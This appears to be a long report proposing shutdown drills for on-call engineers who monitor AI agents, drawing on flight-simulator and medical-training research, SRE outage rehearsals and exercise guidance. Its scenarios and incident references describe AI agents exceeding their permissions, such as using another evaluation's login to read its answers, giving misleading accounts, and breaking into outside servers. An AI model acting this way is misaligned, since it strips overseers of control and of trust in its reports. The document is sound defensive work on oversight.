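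Suppose trainees normally need 10 hours of real practice to reach a set standard, and those who first spend 5 hours in a simulator need only 7. The ratio is (10 − 7) / 5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of real practice. Total training time rises from 10 hours to 12, which may still be worthwhile if simulator hours are cheap or real ones are dangerous.

Additional simulator hours usually save less real practice time. The table below continues the example with invented figures, assuming real practice costs $5,000 an hour and simulation costs $500.

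| Simulator hours | Real hours still needed | Ratio so far | Real hours saved per simulator hour in the latest block | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | $50,000 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | $37,500 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | $35,000 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 0.29 | 0.06 | $36,000 |

A simulator hour here costs a tenth as much as a real one, so it pays for itself only if it saves more than a tenth of a real hour. The last five simulator hours don't save that much, but a manager who looked only at the overall ratio of 0.29 would keep paying for them.

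Each extra hour in a simulator saves less training time on the real task, because trainees first learn whatever the two have in common. After that, what they still need to learn is mostly missing from the simulator. Povenmire and Roscoe measured this with student pilots in 1973. Students who had no time in a ground trainer needed about 45 hours in the air to pass their final test. Three hours in the trainer cut this to about 40, seven hours to about 39 and eleven hours to about 38. The first three hours saved about five hours of flying, and the last four saved less than one.

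An AI laboratory can't apply the ratio directly, because it can't schedule real incidents for training. It could count hours of live drills instead. One group of engineers would practise on replayed logs before moving to live drills, another would do only live drills, and the laboratory would compare how many hours of live drills each group needed to reach the same standard. The result would help the laboratory choose between formats, but it wouldn't show that people who do well in live drills also do well in incidents. The ratio also measures only time, so a simulator can score well even if it teaches trainees a bad habit that the standard doesn't check for.

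### Costly and simple simulators compared

*The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared expensive simulators with cheap ones in medical training. The trainees were learning to interpret heart and lung sounds, perform surgical techniques, or manage complex cases such as cardiac arrest. Trainees who practised on either kind did better than those with no simulator practice. But nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the expensive kind, and the average differences between the two were only 1 or 2 per cent.

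In an experiment on surgical technique, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) taught final-year medical students to remove a stone from the tube between the kidney and the bladder. Some practised on a realistic model that cost about 3,700 Canadian dollars, and others on a $20 model made from household items such as a cup and drinking straws. Both groups did better than students who had only had a lesson, and the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

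Many of these studies were small, and a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one, but small size does not as easily explain average differences so close to zero. However, most of the trainees were beginners, who may not yet be able to use the extra detail in an expensive simulator. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in a meta-analysis of life support courses, found that people who trained on more lifelike manikins had moderately better skills when the course ended, but no clear advantage later.

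In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, Hamstra and colleagues (2014) argue that people use the word "fidelity" for two different things, physical resemblance and functional task alignment, and that the second matters more for learning. For example, a drinking straw looks nothing like part of a patient, but a student can use it to practise guiding an instrument along a narrow tube. They would drop the word "fidelity" and have teachers concentrate on whether trainees are engaged, can treat the exercise as real, and can use what they learn elsewhere. Realistic appearance may help with the first two.

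For a shutdown exercise, functional alignment is harder to achieve than a convincing screen. An instructor could check four things:

- The alert contains only what a real one would contain, including any misleading label.
- Trainees have to go and find the other evidence, and can run out of time before they do.
- Every action they would have on duty is available, including lesser ones such as pausing a single run or cancelling a password.
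- Each action takes as long as it does in reality, and sometimes fails.

Laboratories will probably get the last of these wrong most often, because it is easy to build an exercise in which a trainee types "pause" and the instructor says that the agent has stopped.

### Pressure that looks nothing like the job

Exercises can also achieve emotional fidelity cheaply. McClernon's *Stress Effects on Transfer from Virtual Environment Flight Training* (2009) reports three experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In the first, novices practised in a simulator with a foot in ice water. The second tested whether such training would help in a real aircraft, where the stress came from flying rather than cold.

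McClernon and colleagues recruited 30 people with no flying experience and taught them to make turns in a simple simulator. Half then put a foot in ice water for five minutes while being told to breathe normally, concentrate on the task, and pay close attention to the values they had to maintain. They practised for another ten minutes with the foot still in the water. The other half spent the same time in the simulator without the ice water, and mentally rehearsed the task while the first group got the advice. After a short break, each person flew a light aircraft through ten turns in about 15 minutes, with an instructor beside them.

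The stress-trained group flew more smoothly according to the aircraft's instruments, and instructors who didn't know which training each person had received also rated it higher. Cold water has nothing to do with flying, so the pressure in an exercise apparently doesn't have to resemble the pressure of the job. One theory is that people recall a skill more easily when they are in a state similar to the one they learned it in.

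The researchers made the aircraft unusually similar to the simulator, though. Both had the same main display, and in the air the novices wore blinders that hid the outside view and every other instrument, whereas an operator in an incident has dozens of things to look at. The stress-trained group received coping advice as well as practice under stress, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The task was also to hold a course smoothly, which doesn't involve deciding whether to stop.

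In McClernon's third experiment, people who had trained in the simulator flew better than people who had no training. Norman and colleagues criticised this kind of comparison. It indicates that training in a simulator is better than no training, but not how elaborate the simulator has to be.

A laboratory could start with crude sources of pressure, such as a visible clock, before paying for actors or a replica operations room.

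### Where realism does matter

A convincing simulator that behaves wrongly can be worse than a crude one. In November 2001 an American Airlines jet crashed in New York after its first officer, flying through another aircraft's wake, pushed the rudder hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. US investigators found that the design of the rudder controls and the airline's training had contributed. In one simulator exercise, pilots were told they had met wake turbulence, and the simulator then briefly suppressed the effect of their controls so that the aircraft rolled steeply before they could recover. The investigators thought this could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does, and could have taught him to use the controls in a way that would produce a very different response in flight.

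The exercise lacked functional fidelity where it mattered, and its realism in other respects would only have made the lesson more believable. AI drills could easily have similar faults. If the pause command always works at once, engineers will learn that they needn't check that it worked. If the dangerous agent always writes that it knows its action is unauthorised, they will learn to look for that statement, which an agent like Mythos 5 might never write.

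Physical realism matters when the tools are part of the difficulty. On 19 July OpenAI's responders apparently had no quick way to find and halt the right runs, and a paper exercise would not have shown how long that took. An exercise to measure response time should use the laptop, login and search tool that the engineer has at home at night. It should also start with a real page to the engineer's phone, since many delays could come from an expired password or a muted notification.

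Emotional realism matters most when an exercise tests whether people will act. In the experiments with the emergency guide robot, people stopped trusting a faulty robot in calm simulations but followed it when there was smoke in the hallway. Experienced operators may also need more realistic detail than beginners do, because they rely on small cues to recognise a situation. If an invented log had the wrong cues, they would either realise it was an exercise or learn something false. Real logs avoid this problem, and a laboratory already has plenty.

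### Tabletops, simulated consoles and live drills

A simulated console on which trainees work through recorded logs is a useful middle option between a conversation and a full live drill. There seem to be no published cost figures for any of these formats at AI laboratories, so the staff times in the table are rough guesses.

| Format | Likely cost | What people can learn | What it can't establish |
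|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A day or two to prepare, then two hours for six to ten people | Who may stop what, who has to know, and where the written plan has gaps | Whether anyone would press the button, or whether it works |
| Simulated console with replayed logs | A week or two for the first scenario, then about an hour for each trainee | How to read the evidence, check an agent's story and decide in time | Whether the real tools and the other teams would respond |
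| Live drill on an isolated copy | Several weeks for the first one, then half a day for several teams, plus machines | How to find the run, stop it, confirm the stop and hand over | How people would act if they believed the danger was real |

A tabletop exercise is the cheapest way to discover that two managers each think the other can withdraw a model. Participants can also find out whether anyone knows the legal deadlines for reporting incidents. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that California requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law signed in December 2025 sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly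 disrupts critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A team still arguing about whether it has an incident could miss the 24-hour deadline.

People are poor judges of what they would do under pressure. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram described to 110 people an experiment in which an experimenter tells a volunteer to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. All 110 predicted that they would refuse at some point. When Milgram ran a standard version of the experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting. The shocks were fake, and researchers still argue about how many volunteers guessed this. Still, the volunteers had to stop something that a person with authority wanted to continue, and an engineer may have to do the same while the run's owner is in the chat. An engineer saying "I'd pause it" in a meeting is therefore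 weak evidence of what they would do in a real incident at five in the morning.

A simulated console makes people commit to a decision, and an engineer can face ten alerts in the time a team needs for one tabletop exercise. This makes it the best format for practising on varied cases, including harmless ones. Its main limitation is that a recording doesn't react. If the trainee cancels a password, the recorded agent will carry on using it. An instructor can prepare a few branches for the most likely actions, or end the exercise at the first decision. A laboratory could also let a model continue from a chosen point in a recorded run, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they re-created the AISI incident. The agent would then respond to what the trainee did, but no two trainees would get quite the same test.

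Trainees may also recognise a famous case. Most engineers at an AI company will have read about the message board on OpenAI's software server and will stop anything that looks like it. An exercise is fairer if it uses lesser-known logs from the laboratory's own files.

Only a live drill can show that a stop command fails, that the deputy's phone number is out of date, or that pausing one run leaves three copies of the agent running. But a capable agent could do real harm during a drill, a danger that pilots don't face in a simulator. Anthropic's three incidents began in test environments that were supposed to be offline. For most drills, a simple script that imitates an agent's network traffic and log entries is enough, and it can't launch an attack of its own. If a drill needs a real model, somebody outside the exercise should check that the copy is isolated and keep a separate means of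 stopping it.

A laboratory can test the stop command without a scenario. It can choose an unimportant real run, warn the owner, ask the engineer on duty to pause the run, and time how long all activity takes to stop. Little is lost except computing time, but the test doesn't show whether people will decide well, because the engineer has no judgement to make.

The formats work best when run from cheapest to most expensive, starting with a tabletop, then console exercises, then a live drill. A tabletop can settle in an afternoon a dispute about authority that might otherwise take up half of a live drill involving several teams. Console exercises can then give each engineer enough practice reading logs that the live drill can test the tools and the handovers. A small company that uses another company's model may never need a full live drill, but it should still cancel its agent's passwords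 once to see what breaks.

### What AI organisations rehearse now

The exercises that AI companies and governments have made public are mostly discussions among senior people. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports for the news site Axios that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning includes some work on worst cases, but it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards.

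An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises, though OpenAI may also run other kinds. Companies have good reason to plan for the political consequences of a disaster, but this planning covers what happens after the on-call engineer's work has failed. Curi's report doesn't indicate that engineers took part or that anybody practised stopping a system.

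OpenAI had response plans well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, includes OpenAI's description of its protocols for AI safety incidents, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. Eight months later, OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the people who needed them. It isn't public whether the company had rehearsed its thresholds with the teams that missed those warnings. The case is a good argument for drills if it hadn't, but if it had, it would be important to know what kind of drill failed to expose the problem.

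Anthropic once made an explicit promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company undertook to develop safety procedures for incidents and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. It gave three examples of incidents:

- A model reaches a level of capability that requires the company to pause training.
- Somebody compromises the security of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
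- Users find a severe way around the safeguards of a released model, and the company may have to restrict access to it.

All three involve a decision to stop or restrict something, so the promise was relevant to shutdown decisions. None closely resembles an agent that starts misbehaving in the middle of a test, which happened at Anthropic and elsewhere the following year.

The promise is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company rewrote the whole policy that February, and its list of changes describes the rewrite only as comprehensive, without mentioning exercises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund consider the biggest loss to be the implied commitment to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. Without that commitment, there was less reason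 to rehearse the first of the three incidents, but the other two are as likely as before.

Anthropic may well still run exercises. It describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety, and it has a separate plan for complying with California's AI safety law. That plan covers how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). But because the promise is no longer in the main policy, it falls outside the review that Anthropic commissions about once a year, in which an outside reviewer checks whether the company has kept the policy's main procedural commitments.

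Research institutes have run exercises closer in subject to the operator's problem, but not for operators. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a role-play in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers including China. They had to decide what to do on incomplete intelligence while signs of foreign interference and infrastructure weaknesses kept arriving. One participant remarked that no plan or manual existed for any of it. RAND's simulated crisis and the three European exercises likewise put participants in the position of national leaders. These exercises reproduced the uncertainty of an incident quite well, but participants in such roles never have to find a run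 and stop it.

Governments have begun to ask for preparation without specifying its form. Chinese guidelines issued in September 2025 divide the response to generative AI emergencies into four phases, starting with prevention and preparedness. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines call on providers to invest in preparation before an emergency and assess their own response afterwards. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise let the laboratory choose between a conversation and a live test.

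Specialists seem to regard this kind of work as good value. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects in AI security with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The ranking covers security incidents in general, and playbooks are only the written part of preparing for them. Some of the people behind the study also work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose.

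No AI laboratory appears to have published the results of a drill in which on-call staff had to stop an agent under time pressure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often such drills happen, whether they take place at night, how long people take to stop the right runs, or how many harmless runs they stop by mistake. Companies can reasonably keep the scenarios secret, because publishing the details would expose weak points to attackers and future models might learn about the scenarios from their training data. These reasons don't apply to the number of drills, their format or the response times.

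## A shutdown drill worked through

A laboratory has to build its drill from exercises in other fields because there is no published AI drill to copy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) records one AI developer that had held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months, but the scenario and results don't appear to be public.

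The following 90-minute drill is a proposal. The earlier evidence supports many of its parts, such as the stopping rule and the use of harmless alerts, but nobody has tested the whole drill on people who run AI agents. A laboratory should expect to change it after the first attempt.

### An aim that observers can check

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the US government's guidance on exercises, asks for objectives that are specific, measurable and limited in time. In its example, city staff have to send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. "Improve readiness for a loss of control" would be a poor objective because two observers could disagree about whether it had happened. The shutdown drill has a narrower aim:

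Within 30 minutes of the alert, the on-call engineer either clears it or pauses the run and confirms that all the run's activity has stopped. The engineer clears the alert by showing in writing that the agent had permission for the action, the target and the login it used.

The time limit follows OpenAI's 30-minute rule, and a laboratory with a different rule should use its own.

In HSEEP, a "drill" is an exercise that checks a single function in one organisation against an established standard. HSEEP calls for clear plans beforehand, so a laboratory that hasn't decided who may pause a run should settle that in a tabletop exercise first.

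### How software engineers rehearse outages

Site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep large websites running, already practise for emergencies. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a role-playing game called Wheel of Misfortune, ideally played every week. A game master picks two engineers to be on call and announces an alert. They say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. They have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause. The scenario may come from an old outage that newer colleagues missed. The game master plays any other team they need to contact, and can add urgency by announcing that the company is losing money.

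A drill like this takes very little equipment. The team behind GOV.UK PaaS, a British government platform for hosting online services, ran a similar workshop. According to *Wheel of misfortune incident rehearsal for GOV.UK PaaS* (2021), the technical lead listed ways the platform could fail, how each failure would affect users and how to fix it. The team used the effect on users to decide which failures to practise first. An AI laboratory could rank its scenarios by how much harm the agent could do to outsiders.

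Every quarter, Google's search team also predicts how a healthy system will respond to damage, then slowly damages it to test the prediction. Google founded a larger programme, Disaster Recovery Testing, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes one of its exercises, a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters. Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40.

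These accounts are good evidence that rehearsals expose broken procedures, but weaker evidence that rehearsals improve judgement, because none of them compares engineers who took part with engineers who didn't. Google's training chapter also says that no amount of practice fully prepares someone to be on call.

Deciding whether to shut down an AI agent also differs from responding to an outage. When a website goes down, everyone agrees that something is wrong and wants the service back, but an agent that triggers an alert may be working well, and its owner wants it to continue. The engineer has to decide whether to interrupt it. A shutdown drill therefore needs participants with reasons to delay the shutdown, and a version in which nothing is wrong.

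### The people

The drill involves three trainees, an executive and three organisers. It takes about ten and a half hours of staff time in total, plus preparation.

| Role | Who plays it | What they bring |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Trainee | The alert, the agent's log and the pause command |
| Evaluation lead | Trainee | Knowledge of the agent's task and recent changes to the run |
| Security responder | Trainee | Server records, the register of logins and old alerts |
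| Executive | Someone senior who doesn't manage the trainees | A launch deadline and a strong wish to finish the run |
| Director | Organiser | Control of the timeline, and the voices of everyone else the trainees contact |
| Safety controller | Organiser | A watch for real emergencies, and a separate means of ending the drill |
| Observer | Organiser | A record of what people did, when and why |

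The drill divides the evidence between three people to test whether they share it. The engineer could practise alone, but OpenAI concluded from its incident that recognising strange behaviour by agents can take several specialist teams. The evaluation lead gets a card with the relevant facts and may argue for continuing, but shouldn't invent anything.

This departs from some official advice. CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Tabletop Exercise Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, a template for organisers, assumes that all players receive information at the same time and that other responders cooperate, and it rules out "trick questions". Those assumptions suit a discussion between agencies testing a shared plan, but they would remove most of the difficulty from a shutdown decision. The director should tell trainees at the start that they hold different evidence and that some people may be mistaken,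 busy or unhelpful. To keep the drill fair, every fact needed for the decision must be available to anyone who asks the right person.

CISA tells organisers to clarify information when necessary but not to coach. Google's game masters intervene more, steering players away from false leads. Hints are useful in a first session, when trainees are learning the method, but in later sessions they would keep organisers from seeing whether trainees could have found the answer themselves.

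### The scenario and its logs

In the drill's scenario, it is 2:30 on Sunday morning. An AI agent has been fixing bugs in a large piece of software since Wednesday as part of an evaluation before the model's launch. The run should finish at 6:00 on Tuesday, three hours before the launch meeting. Pausing it would lose at least four hours of work, so the results would miss the meeting.

The drill is deliberately designed so that a needless pause does some damage. The operator's card says to pause whenever the engineer is unsure and pausing would do little harm, so if that were the case here, the engineer could stop the run at once and would have little to decide. Instead, the engineer has good reason to investigate first.

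The alert shows that the agent has connected to an internal storage server that isn't on its approved list. On Friday, staff moved the agent's test data to that server and forgot to update the list. This is a reassuring explanation for the connection, but it doesn't establish which login the agent used or whether it opened only its own files.

Organisers can start with the log of an uneventful real run and change a few entries. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* recommends re-creating past incidents, but trainees would recognise well-known ones too easily. The log should begin some time before the alert, so that trainees get used to the agent having a head start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that 2025 exercises about a possible loss of control showed monitoring and response lagging well behind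 what AI models could do.

A simple script replays the log on an isolated copy of the laboratory's system and generates harmless activity, so the pause command has something to stop. No AI model takes part. Google likewise suggests practising on a system that engineers have taken off live traffic, or on a smaller test copy. Krishnan warns that a test copy's settings may differ from the real system's, so a pause command that works in the drill could fail on a real run.

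The scenario should include what the agent accessed and whose login it used, but not how it got the login or how to evade the laboratory's monitors. Trainees don't need those details to decide whether to pause, and without them a leaked drill file wouldn't help anyone attack the laboratory.

Organisers will have to answer questions they didn't expect, so they need a one-page list of the facts, which HSEEP calls the "ground truth". It might state that the agent hasn't sent anything outside the laboratory and that only one copy is running. It should also include a short reply for the agent to give if somebody questions it, such as "I opened the files I needed for my task." The agent gives this reply whether or not it had permission to open them, so the trainees still have to check.

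### The timeline

The drill opens with ten minutes of instructions, followed by 55 minutes of play and 25 minutes of discussion. CISA recommends no more than half an hour for the discussion immediately after an exercise.

During play, organisers introduce eight injects, which are messages or events that the trainees have to deal with. The table is for a scenario in which the agent has exceeded its permissions.

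| Minute | Inject | What it tests | Sound response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A page reports a connection to an unlisted storage server | Getting started with little information | Writes down the time and the deadline, then opens the log and the approved list | Reads the log from the top without watching the clock |
| 4 | The evaluation lead explains that the test data moved on Friday | Whether a true explanation ends the inquiry too soon | Confirms the move, then asks about the login and the files | Clears the alert because the server is no longer a mystery |
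| 8 | A colleague half-remembers an agent "wandering around" a storage server last month | Making use of a vague warning | Asks when it happened, and has the security responder search old alerts | Ignores the colleague, or treats the memory as proof |
| 12 | The executive writes that the launch meeting can't move | Keeping to the rule when a pause is expensive | Acknowledges the cost and says when the run will pause unless the team clears the alert | Agrees to wait beyond the deadline |
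| 16 | An AI triage tool labels the alert "expected test activity" | Resisting a machine's verdict | Opens the evidence behind the label and finds only the agent's own log | Gives the label as a reason to clear the alert |
| 20 | The security responder learns that the agent used a different login from the one in the evaluation plan | Sharing and acting on evidence that doesn't fit | Passes it on at once; the team looks up the login and the engineer pauses the run | Assumes that Friday's move explains the login too |
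| 24 | The incident commander doesn't answer the phone | Acting without a manager | Pauses the run if it is still going, then calls the deputy about any wider action | Keeps redialling while the agent works |
| 40 | The executive asks the team to restart the run | Resisting an early restart | Keeps the run stopped and explains who can approve a restart and what they need to know | Restarts it, or promises a time |

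The explanation at minute 4 resembles the one OpenAI's responders accepted on 27 June. Trainees can discover in a minute or two that the drill's explanation is incomplete, but they have to think to look.

The colleague's memory is based on OpenAI's May sighting of the message board. One vague recollection isn't enough reason for an engineer to pause an expensive run, but searching old alerts takes little time, and someone else can do it while the engineer reads the log.

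The evidence at minute 20 comes from the storage server's own record. Trainees should learn to look for records like this one, which the agent can't change.

HSEEP lists what organisers should write down for every inject. The entry for minute 20 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number and time | 6; minute 20, or earlier if a trainee asks for the record |
| Type and method | Inject; message in the security channel |
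| From | Storage team, played by the director |
| To | Security responder |
| Message | "This is an exercise. The agent's login doesn't match the evaluation plan. This is an exercise." |
| Expected response | Tells the engineer, finds the owner of the login, and checks which files the agent opened |
| Objective | Clear the alert with evidence, or pause within 30 minutes |
| Notes | Write down when the engineer hears about it and what the team does next |

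The times are only a guide. CISA tells organisers to release information that depends on a player's action as soon as the player takes that action, and not before. So an engineer who asks for the server record at minute 5 should get it then. If the team pauses the run at minute 9, the observer notes the time and the exercise continues. The executive then complains about the pause instead of sending the reminder, which tests the team at least as well.

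Some teams will neither pause the run nor clear the alert. HSEEP recommends preparing a "contingency inject" in case players don't do something the rest of the exercise depends on. At minute 30, the director can announce that the software has paused the run by default. The observer records that the team missed its deadline, and the trainees still get to practise handling the restart.

Players should issue every command themselves instead of describing it. CISA also asks players to announce each action so that observers don't miss it. An engineer might say, "I'm pausing the run now," then check activity on the test machines before saying the run has stopped.

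### The innocent twin

The drill has a second version that begins the same way but in which the agent has done nothing wrong, so trainees can't succeed by pausing every time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a safety-engineering method to an AI agent working inside a company and identifies four ways the shutdown decision can go wrong: not shutting the agent down when necessary, shutting it down when unnecessary, shutting it down too late, and keeping it off for too long. The dangerous version tests whether trainees stop the agent too late or not at all, and the innocent version tests whether they stop it needlessly or for too long.

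The first seven injects use the same words in both versions. Only the evidence that trainees have to look up is different:

| Evidence or decision | Dangerous version | Innocent version |
|---|---|---|
| Register of logins | The login belongs to another evaluation | The security team gave this run a new login on Friday |
| Files the agent opened | Answers for the other evaluation | Test data for its own task |
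| Old alert the colleague remembers | Another agent read files outside its task | Another agent was reading files it had permission to use |
| Sound decision | Pause the run and check the other evaluation | Clear the alert in writing and let the run continue |
| Sound reply to the executive at minute 40 | The run stays stopped | If the team paused it, it can resume; if not, the executive gets a short explanation |

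The odd login at minute 20 looks equally suspicious in both versions, so an engineer who pauses as soon as it appears will be right in only one. An engineer who first checks the register, which takes only a minute, can be right in both.

The engineer isn't always at fault for pausing in the innocent version. If the security responder can't open the register before time runs out, the rule still requires the engineer to pause. The laboratory then needs to give its staff quicker access to the register, since more practice at judging alerts wouldn't help.

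The request at minute 40 changes most between the versions. If the team has paused a harmless run, the executive is right to ask for a restart. Trainees who refuse until they have done a full investigation are making Mylius's fourth mistake. They should record why the alert was harmless and let the run resume. If the team never paused the harmless run, the director replaces the restart request with a question about its progress.

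Organisers can toss a coin to choose the version before a session. They should tell trainees that either is possible, and explain that the even split is convenient for practice and doesn't reflect how often real alerts are dangerous. The same team can't usefully play both versions as a surprise, because the second time it would know which document to check. Two teams could play different versions in the same week and compare their decisions afterwards.

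### Raising the pressure over three sessions

The full timeline is too much for a first attempt. Barry, a Google engineer who has given a talk on simulated outages, recommends adjusting the stress to the needs of the trainee. One way to build up to all eight injects is:

| Session | Injects | Conditions | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The alert, the explanation, the odd login and the restart request | No time limit; trainees may stop and ask questions | Both, one after the other |
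| 2 | Adds the colleague, the launch deadline and the triage label | A 30-minute limit, and the executive in the chat | Chosen by coin toss |
| 3 | All eight | A page at an unannounced time, a senior observer, and a pause command that fails at first | Chosen by coin toss |

In the first session, trainees compare the two versions openly and work out which evidence distinguishes them. Each later session needs a different story, or trainees will remember from the first session to check the login. In the second, an agent might be using more chips than its plan allows, and the crucial document might be a record of who approved the increase. In the third, an agent might be sending messages to customers from a new address.

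Organisers should decide between sessions whether the team is ready to move on. If the engineer stops checking the evidence once the executive starts writing in session 2, the team should repeat the session with a new story and a silent executive.

The third session starts with a page to the engineer's phone at any time within an agreed week. Organisers should avoid the middle of the night unless everyone has agreed to it and can rest afterwards, since a tired engineer may soon have to handle a real alert.

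The first pause command fails in this session, so the trainees have to notice that the agent is still active and stop it another way, such as by asking the security responder to disconnect the test machines. The organisers must make sure the other method works.

To simulate an unreachable incident commander, organisers can tell the real one not to answer. Google goes further in its disaster tests by barring key staff, experts and leaders from taking part, to find out whether everyone else can manage without them. An AI laboratory could try the same with the engineer everybody usually calls.

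### Safeguards

Everyone in the drill needs a phrase that ends it immediately. CISA's template suggests "real-world emergency". "Stop" and "pause" would be bad choices because trainees will say them throughout the exercise. Anyone may use the phrase without giving a reason, including someone who feels unwell or finds the pressure too much. The safety controller then halts the script, the director tells every participant that the drill is over, and each of them confirms it.

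Another engineer should take over the real on-call phone during the drill. If a serious alert arrives, the safety controller ends the drill and the trainees can help with the real incident. Under HSEEP, organisers should plan how they would halt, postpone or cancel an exercise.

Every page, message and call should begin and end with "This is an exercise", as CISA recommends. That makes the drill slightly less frightening, but it stops an overheard call from alarming people who aren't taking part. Someone might copy the label into a real message, by mistake or on purpose, so the safety controller should also keep a list of the drill's alerts where agents can't reach it. Staff who doubt an alert can ask the controller, and should treat any alert missing from the list as real.

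Even a well-planned exercise can do damage. Krishnan reports that Google's disaster tests have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. The company has people from several technical teams review each test beforehand and requires a plan for undoing it. It also exempts systems from the tests if its engineers already know they would fail. Similarly, an AI laboratory that knows it can't stop every copy of a model should build a way to do so before it asks trainees to try.

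Managers should not use the results in performance reviews, pay decisions or discipline. Trainees will hesitate if they expect a bad mark for a needless stop, and will choose to pause every time if they expect one for a missed stop. They may also hide their confusion from the observer, who most needs to see it. Krishnan similarly advises people to fix the problem after a failure instead of reprimanding a person or team. The observer can give the laboratory's leaders the times and faults without names, and discuss individual mistakes only with the people who made them.

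A laboratory may still need to know whether someone is ready to go on call. Google says some of its teams set a final test for this. Such a test should be separate from the drill, and people should know about it in advance, so that they can make mistakes in the drill without losing their place on the rota.

Before the trainees arrive, the safety controller should start the script, pause it with the command they will use, and check that all activity stops. The controller should test the backup method too. These checks cover only the copy, so the laboratory also has to try the command on an unimportant real run.

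The emergency tool that operators need may not exist. In June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network and disrupted ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that recovery took longer because it had no emergency tool for quickly restoring the connections. It said it was planning regular recovery drills.

A tool can also depend on the system that has failed. In Google's simulated earthquake, staff needed to redirect alerts to other offices, but doing so relied on a system that was down in the scenario. A laboratory should check whether its pause command would still work if responders had disconnected the affected servers, or if the agent had taken control of them. If it wouldn't, the laboratory should fix the command before the drill.

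## Scoring, debriefing and repeating drills

The result of a single drill is weak evidence of good judgement. A team that tossed a coin to decide whether to pause the run would be right half the time, and would get through three drills without a mistake one time in eight. But people find it hard to ignore the result when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, and their outcomes. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of these experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20, and found the same bias.

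Scoring an operator reliably takes more than one scenario, even with a careful grader. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) had 18 anaesthetists each manage two simulated emergencies. Trained raters agreed fairly well about each performance, but the doctors' scores in the two emergencies correlated at only about 0.2. The researchers estimate that a minimally reliable score would take more than 20 scenarios, and that adding raters would barely help. With 18 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6, so the figure of 20 is rough.

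Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Eight of the doctors averaged 3.2 out of 9 for teamwork and decision-making in one emergency and 5.9 in the other. A laboratory that ran a hard drill in March and an easy one in June would see scores improve even if its training had no effect. It can control for this by giving half its teams the drills in the opposite order.

### Scoring the decision, its speed and the flow of information

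An observer should score these three things separately. Suppose three teams play the shutdown drill, two of them in the version where the agent is innocent:

| Team | What it did | Decision | Speed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (innocent agent) | Cleared the alert at minute 6 because the test data had moved | Poor; nobody checked the login | Fast | Nobody asked for the server's record |
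| B (innocent agent) | Paused at minute 29 because the register of logins wouldn't open | Sound under the rule | Just in time | The odd login reached the engineer within a minute |
| C (dangerous agent) | Paused at minute 29 after checking the register | Sound | Just in time | The security responder sat on the odd login for eight minutes |

Team A is the one that needs more training in judgement. B needs a register that opens, and C needs practice in passing things on. Scoring only by results would not show these needs, because A and C would pass and B would fail.

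A grader who doesn't know which version the team played can score the decision from a record that stops when the team makes it. The grader checks whether the team established the action, the target and the login, and whether its choice followed the rule given what it knew.

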